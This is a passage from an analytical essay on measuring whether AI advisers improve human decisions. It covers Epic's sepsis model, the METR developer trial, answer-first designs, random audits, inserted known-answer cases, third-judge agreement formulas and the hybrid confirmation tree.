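In 85% of the hospital stays with sepsis, staff had ordered something suggesting they suspected it, such as antibiotics or a blood culture, before the patient met the criteria. Before those orders, the model was no better than guessing. The orders then went into the patient's record, which the model used for its next prediction. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in a news release that some of the model's data probably encoded the clinicians' own suspicions (quoted in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Becker's Hospital Review).

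A doctor who remembered the alerts and the final diagnoses would have seen the model flag nearly four out of five sepsis patients. The model's agreement with the doctors was misleading in the same way as a chatbot's when it repeats the user's opinion, except that the doctors had revealed their opinion through their orders. Outcome feedback wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the patients did have sepsis. Someone had to compare the time of each alert with the time of the first order to notice it.

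Part of the drop may instead occur because early predictions have less information to work with. Kamran and colleagues also didn't measure how accurately doctors would have predicted sepsis without the model, so they didn't show that it was less accurate than the doctors it advised. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations, using different workflows, had published evidence of benefits to patients. However, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies of the model and found an AUROC of 0.65, below the range of 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

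Epic's second version, released in 2022, is clearly better. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When they counted only predictions made before staff had shown signs of suspecting sepsis, the new model still scored 0.80 to 0.90. But with the alert level set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of alerts were correct, depending on the health system. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

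Even in this test, the outcomes depended partly on staff decisions. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. Someone with sepsis whom nobody tested or treated would count as not having it, and a model that missed that patient would be scored as correct. An alert can also prompt staff to order the culture and antibiotics that later count as confirming it. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, but they think the effect was probably small, because recorded sepsis rates didn't change after the new model arrived and because staff had already been getting alerts from the old one.

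### Why impressions do not replace outcomes

When records are this hard to interpret, people may rely on their impression of whether an AI helps. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial in which METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested such impressions among programmers. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, according to Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

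The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, according to Qi and Wang (2026) in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*. They had expected it to make them more than 20% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them time.

METR measured time, not accuracy, so the trial doesn't show that the AI was a weaker adviser or that it made the code worse. But how long a task takes is easier to observe than whether a diagnosis was correct, and these experts still misjudged the AI's effect on their time. They could see how long a task took with the AI but not how long the same task would have taken without it. METR could estimate the difference only because it had chosen at random which tasks they could use AI for.

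The developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now very old models, so we can infer little about current tools from the slowdown. METR published a follow-up in February 2026, but it doesn't settle how much AI now speeds up experienced programmers. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), METR warned that selection effects may have made the people or tasks in the study atypical, and called its results for newly recruited developers "very weak evidence". The 2025 trial is still useful because it found a gap between what people believed and what happened, and such a gap could exist even with an AI that saves time.

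Some of the problems caused by using AI also fall on other people. *Vibe Coding* cites data from Faros AI, a company that tracks software work, on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. The data don't prove that AI caused the extra bugs. If it did, a developer would notice finishing sooner, but a colleague might find the bugs.

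## The view that the adviser must be tested separately

If ordinary work misleads users about an AI adviser's accuracy, more of the same work won't correct the error. Supporters of separate testing therefore want someone to collect evidence deliberately, as METR did when it chose at random which tasks developers could use AI for. For each case, a complete test needs the answer the user would have given alone, the AI's answer and the correct answer. Everyday records usually lack at least one of these.

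### Recording the user's answer before the advice

Prison officials in Catalonia use a program, RisCanvi, that rates inmates' risk of reoffending. They see its rating first, then confirm or change it. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, officials agree with the program 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions are correct. The records can't show what the officials would have decided alone, because the officials never enter their own judgement before seeing the rating. Software can fix this by hiding the AI's answer until the user has committed to their own.

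Recording an answer first may also make people rely less on the AI. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 animal X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's warnings with the image, and eight entered a diagnosis before seeing them. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw the warnings with the image reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who entered a diagnosis first.

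The radiologists who answered first then changed only about 5% of the diagnoses on which they and the AI differed. If the 80% user followed the 65% adviser in a random 5% of their disagreements, their accuracy would fall by less than 1 percentage point. But following a 90% adviser equally rarely would raise it by only half a point. Answering first may therefore just strengthen people's habit of discounting advice.

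Other experiments suggest that answering first protects people only partly from wrong advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

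When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for the three groups combined who had to answer first, click or wait before seeing it. But those three groups identified the right ingredient in only 27% of these cases, while people with no AI did so in 49%. The three groups did not differ significantly from one another, so the benefit may come from any delay that makes people think.

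In an experiment modelled on RisCanvi, having people answer before they saw the AI's verdict made it possible to measure their unaided accuracy, but didn't protect their final decisions. *The impact of AI errors* reports that 150 people judged three criminal cases from witness statements, with a fictitious AI that gave the wrong verdict in the third. In that case, 66% of people who judged before seeing the AI's verdict were right, compared with 37% of people who judged afterwards. After the first group saw the wrong verdict and could confirm or change their answers, only 43% of them were right. About as many chose a noncommittal "medium" probability of guilt. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, also found that answering first didn't make final decisions more accurate when the AI was wrong.

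Doctors may benefit more from making an initial diagnosis before they see the AI's advice. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (Jiamin Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that physicians who did this made the most accurate diagnoses. They were also better at telling right advice from wrong than physicians who received the advice along with the clinical information.

However, a trial of 70 clinicians found no significant difference in overall scores between those who saw an AI's analysis first and those who answered first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave the clinicians difficult cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%. Answering first took about a minute longer per case, on cases that took more than ten minutes, but this difference wasn't significant either.

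The same trial shows why the AI shouldn't see the user's first answer. Clinicians who answered first pasted their diagnoses into the chat with the case. Although the researchers instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering these diagnoses, its own list included all three of them in 48% of a sample of cases. When the AI hadn't seen a clinician's diagnoses for the case, its list included all three only 3% of the time. Each group had only 29 cases, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is too large to be chance.

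Long use of an AI can also change people's first answers, so an employer may want to withhold it on a random share of cases and compare accuracy with and without it. Showing that the coin-tossing user is less accurate with the 65% adviser (72.5%) than without it (80%) would take about 500 cases with the adviser and 500 without. The comparison also would not reveal any lasting loss of skill, because a user who has lost skill does worse on the unaided cases too.

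### Auditing a random sample

First answers show where the user and the AI disagreed, but not who was right. To find out, an auditor can pick cases at random, including those where nobody took action, and establish the correct answer to each. For example, a hospital could arrange follow-up scans for some of the patients it sent home, or ask experts who have seen neither answer to review those patients' files.

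On questions with two possible answers, the auditor needs to check only disagreements, and about 57 of them are enough when the user is 80% accurate and the adviser is 65% accurate. In the earlier biopsy example, a doctor who ignored the AI would already have biopsy results for about 20 of 57 randomly chosen disagreements. The hospital would have to investigate the other 37, and about two of those patients would have a cancer that the doctor had missed. If the audit left out these 37 cases, it would wrongly favor the AI.

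Doctors can't do biopsies on apparently healthy people just to test software, and a less invasive test may miss some cancers. A lender can test an AI more easily, by approving a few randomly chosen applicants whom the AI would refuse. The lender in the earlier example follows an AI that is right in either 90% or 65% of cases. Among the applicants the AI refuses, 31% would repay if it is the more accurate version and 68% if it is the less accurate one. The lender could make 12 such loans and conclude that the AI is the less accurate version if at least seven are repaid. With this rule, the lender would identify the less accurate AI about 85% of the time and mistake the more accurate one for it about 4% of the time.

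About four of the 12 loans would default if the AI were the less accurate version, and about eight if it were the more accurate one. The audit therefore costs more when the AI is more accurate, which could tempt a lender to stop auditing a system that seems to work.

An audit is also only as reliable as the answers it treats as correct. In the veterinary experiment, a finding counted as present if a majority of radiologists voted that it was, and radiologists often disagreed with one another.

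A random sample can also hide an AI's weaknesses on unusual cases. In the earlier example, the AI is right on 95% of routine cases and 50% of unusual ones, and one case in ten is unusual. Only about 11 of 57 random disagreements would involve unusual cases, and the AI would be right in most of the 57. An auditor who suspected a problem with unusual cases could sample those separately, and about 20 disagreements would be enough to show that the user, who is right 80% of the time, is more accurate on them.

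### Inserting cases with known answers

Airport security can test officers on cases whose answers are already known. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger describe X-ray machines that add artificial images of threats during routine baggage screening. If the officer doesn't spot the threat in time, the machine displays a message that they missed a projected image. It also displays a message when the officer finds the threat, or raises an alarm when the machine hasn't projected one.

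*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that real bombs and guns are so rare that officers would otherwise get hardly any feedback. People also tend to miss things they seldom see. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports experiments in which similar test images, with feedback, helped people find rare targets. But getting better at searching won't necessarily make people better at judging an adviser.

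A hospital could test an AI adviser in the same way by adding old scans, whose diagnoses are already established, to a radiologist's normal work. The radiologist would give an initial answer, see the AI's real suggestion, make a final decision, and then learn the diagnosis. These cases would reveal the cancers the AI missed as well as its false alarms.

The hospital can save the radiologist's time by first testing the AI alone on thousands of old scans. If the AI is right on 65% of them, a radiologist who is right on 80% needs about 72 inserted cases to show that they are more accurate than the AI, instead of the 140 needed when both accuracies are unknown. At one inserted case a day among 20 real ones, that would still take more than three months. Ten radiologists could pool their results and finish in about seven working days, but they would learn only whether the AI is less accurate than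 their average.

Inserted cases can mislead if they differ from ordinary work. An AI may do unusually well on old scans that were in its training data, and a user who recognises a test case may take more care than usual. If the hospital chooses scans because the AI got them wrong, it can test whether radiologists resist wrong advice, as Dratsch and colleagues did, but it can't measure the AI's accuracy.

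The closest experiment with an AI adviser let people examine its weaknesses in a training exercise. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked 234 people to spot the fakes in two sets of ten hotel reviews, with advice from an AI that was right on 80% of each set. Between the sets, most participants worked through eight more reviews, and the AI was right about only half of them. They judged whether its advice was correct, edited the words it had highlighted as evidence, and then saw the correct answers.

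The exercise didn't help people estimate the AI's accuracy. Those who did it also switched to the AI's answer less often when they disagreed with it (28% of the time, down from 34%), and their accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. They accepted fewer of the AI's correct suggestions and were no better at resisting its wrong ones.

Relying less on the AI was harmful here because the AI was more accurate than the participants. With a weaker adviser, the same change could have helped. The exercise seems to have made people more cautious without teaching them when caution was justified, perhaps because it showed them an AI that was right on 50% of cases when the one they were using was right on 80%. He and colleagues chose that mixture of right and wrong advice to encourage critical thinking. A test meant to show users how accurate an AI is would need to include AI errors in the same proportion as they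 occur in the users' real work.

### Adding a third judge

When nobody can establish the correct answers, a user can sometimes use a third judge to find out whether they or an AI is more accurate. They can't tell this from how often they and the AI agree. But if the third judge's errors are independent of both the user's and the AI's, the more accurate of the two will agree with the third judge more often. The third judge can be less accurate than both, as long as all three are right more than half the time.

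Three agreement rates are enough to calculate all three accuracies. Let the user, the AI and the third judge be right with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c* on questions with two possible answers. As before, the user and the AI agree with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives a number that we can call *E*(user, AI), which factors neatly:

*E*(user, AI) = 2 × agreement rate − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1).

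The other two pairs work the same way. Multiplying the two numbers that involve the user, and dividing by the one that doesn't, cancels *b* and *c*:

(2*a* − 1)² = *E*(user, AI) × *E*(user, third) / *E*(AI, third).

If the accuracies are 80%, 65% and 70%, the user agrees with the AI on 59% of cases and with the third judge on 62%, and the AI agrees with the third judge on 56%. The three values of *E* are 0.18, 0.24 and 0.12. Then 0.18 × 0.24 / 0.12 = 0.36, whose square root is 0.6, so *a* is 80%. Dividing 0.18 and 0.24 by 0.6 gives 0.3 and 0.4, from which *b* is 65% and *c* is 70%. (The negative square root gives accuracies of 20%, 35% and 30%, which would produce the same agreement rates. This is why the method has to assume that the judges usually do better than chance.)

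The method needs much more data than an audit does. When the user and the AI disagree, a third judge with 70% accuracy sides with the user only 57% of the time, although the user is right 68% of the time. Showing that the user is more accurate would take about 360 disagreements, or nearly 900 cases in total. With a judge who is 90% accurate, about 90 disagreements would be enough.

Shared errors are a more serious problem, because more data won't fix them. This table shows what happens if the third judge repeats someone else's answer on 30% of cases and answers independently, with 70% accuracy, on the rest. The user's true accuracy is 80% and the AI's is 65% throughout:

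| Third judge | Agrees with user | Agrees with AI | Estimated accuracy of user | Estimated accuracy of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 62% | 56% | 80% | 65% |
| Repeats the AI on 30% of cases | 61% | 69% | 66% | 78% |
| Repeats the user on 30% of cases | 73% | 57% | 89% | 62% |

In the second row, the method wrongly ranks the AI above the user, and a user who believed the result would start deferring to a less accurate adviser. If the third judge repeats the AI's answer on about 13% of cases, that is enough to make the AI and the user look equally accurate. A second AI model is therefore a risky choice of third judge, since models with similar training may make similar mistakes.

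A human colleague is more likely than an AI to share the user's errors. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found in *The hybrid confirmation tree* that people agreed with one another, and with the AI, more than their accuracies alone would predict. This extra agreement was greater between people than between people and the AI in five of the six datasets, which included skin cancer diagnoses and geopolitical forecasts. Checking the user's answers against a colleague's would therefore usually make the user look more accurate than they are, which could lead the user to ignore a better AI.

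Adding a fourth judge can help reveal shared errors. Four judges produce six pairwise agreement rates but have only four unknown accuracies, so the user's accuracy can be estimated from different sets of three judges that include the user. If those estimates differ, some of the judges must be sharing errors.

### Keeping the AI's answer from the user

A weaker adviser does harm by changing the user's answer, which an organisation can prevent by not showing the user the advice. In the "hybrid confirmation tree", a person and an AI decide separately. Their answer is final if they agree, and a second person decides if they don't.

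Berger, Analytis and colleagues calculate the tree's accuracy by adding up the three ways it can reach a right answer. Let each person be right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *m*, with independent errors. Both the first person and the AI can be right, or the second person can correctly side with either of them:

accuracy = *hm* + *h*²(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*mh*.

With people at 80% and the AI at 65%, this is 0.52 + 0.224 + 0.104, or 84.8%. Subtracting *h* and simplifying shows how much the tree adds to one person's accuracy:

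gain = *h*(1 − *h*)(2*m* − 1).

The gain is positive whenever the AI is right more than half the time, even if it is much less accurate than the people. The AI never overrules anyone here. It mainly determines which cases get a second opinion, and an AI with 65% accuracy is good enough to do that usefully. Nobody has to know whether the AI is the weaker partner:

| AI's accuracy | Accuracy of an 80% user who follows half the disagreements at random | Accuracy of the tree | Cases that need a second person |
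|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 80% | 50% |
| 65% | 72.5% | 84.8% | 41% |
| 80% | 80% | 89.6% | 32% |
| 90% | 85% | 92.8% | 26% |

Some of the gain comes from the second person's work. A majority vote among three people who are each 80% accurate would be right 89.6% of the time, more often than the tree with the 65% AI. But the vote would need an average of 2.32 people per case, while the tree would need 1.41.

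In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared the tree with ordinary AI advice in ten existing datasets containing about 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. They simulated the tree by pairing people who had judged the same cases without help. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

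In most of these datasets, the AI was more accurate than the people. One exception was a dataset of book reviews, where people correctly judged whether a review was positive or negative 88% of the time and the AI 84%. On those reviews, the tree beat AI advice by about 2 points and needed a second person in 22% of cases. In another dataset, a model judged news headlines and was right only 52% of the time. The tree's estimated advantage there was 3 points, but the uncertainty ranged from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 10.

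When the AI was wrong, the tree also did worse than ordinary advice, by about 12 points on average. The second person often made the same mistake as the AI, and rejected its wrong answers in only 47% of disagreements, while people who received advice directly rejected 80%. The tree did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, and the second person accepted 71% of its correct answers, compared with 34% for people who received advice.

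At those rates, the 65% adviser would still lower the 80% user's accuracy. If the second person accepted 71% of the AI's right answers and 53% of its wrong ones, the tree's accuracy would be about 74%, compared with about 79% for the user at the rates for ordinary advice. This comparison probably understates the tree's accuracy, because a second person who was also right 80% of the time would reject wrong answers more often than the people in these datasets did. But the formula's 84.8% depends on independent errors, and real people and AI systems often find the same cases difficult. In the earlier example of overlapping errors, where only the user is right on 20 cases in 100 and only the AI on 5, an independent second person who was right 80% of the time would leave accuracy at 80%, the same as the user alone.

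The tree also fails if the first person looks at the AI's answer before deciding. If they follow it in a random half of disagreements, many of their new mistakes will match the AI's, so the second person will never see them. With the 65% AI, the tree's accuracy then falls from 84.8% to about 75%, which is lower than the first person's accuracy alone.

When people do follow the procedure, the tree also produces data for testing the AI. A second person independently judges every case where the first person and the AI disagree, so an organisation can count how often the second person agrees with the first. If each person is right 80% of the time and the AI 65% of the time, about 160 disagreements would be enough to show that the people are more accurate, provided that the people don't tend to make the same errors.

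### Expense, resentment and outdated results

Critics can object that this testing costs too much, because a second person for 41% of cases is a large continuing expense. Berger and colleagues accept that organisations must weigh that expense against the value of fewer mistakes. They suggest giving the second role to the most accurate people, who would then see only the harder cases.

A user who handles 20 cases a day and tosses a coin whenever they disagree with the 65% adviser makes about 1.5 extra mistakes a day. After 38 working days, they have made as many extra mistakes as there are disagreements to check in a one-off audit. Whether the audit is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake does. An organisation that only wants to comply with the law may not bother, since the EU's rules on AI accuracy don't require anyone to measure how accurate users are without the AI.

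An office worker who uses a chatbot for tax questions can do a rougher test with little effort. The worker writes down answers to about 27 questions, asks the chatbot the same questions without revealing those answers, and looks up the 11 or so on which the two disagree. If the worker is right 80% of the time and the chatbot 65%, there is about a 90% chance that the worker will be right more often than the chatbot on the questions they disagree about.

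Users may also resent being tested or slowed down. In the meal experiment, people tended to perform worse with the designs they trusted more and more wanted to use. But almost all the clinicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues enjoyed using the AI, whether they answered before or after seeing its analysis.

Resentment may depend more on what happens to the results. Airport security officers must attend remedial training if their monthly detection scores fall below a set standard, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Radiologists who expected the same treatment might secretly consult the AI before entering their "unaided" answers, which would ruin the measurement. A hospital can reduce that temptation by promising not to use the results to judge individuals.

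The last objection is that suppliers update their models, so a test result may describe a version that no longer exists. But a hospital that keeps its audited cases, with the radiologists' first answers and the correct diagnoses, can test a new version on them without more work from the radiologists. It must keep those cases out of the supplier's training data and add new ones as its patients change.

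Frequent updates mainly prevent users from detecting small differences in accuracy. Suppose a supplier replaces its model every 60 working days, and a user who handles 20 cases a day starts a new test each time. The user would need about seven days to detect a 65% adviser, which leaves plenty of time to use the result, but 55 days to detect a 75% adviser, which leaves only a week.
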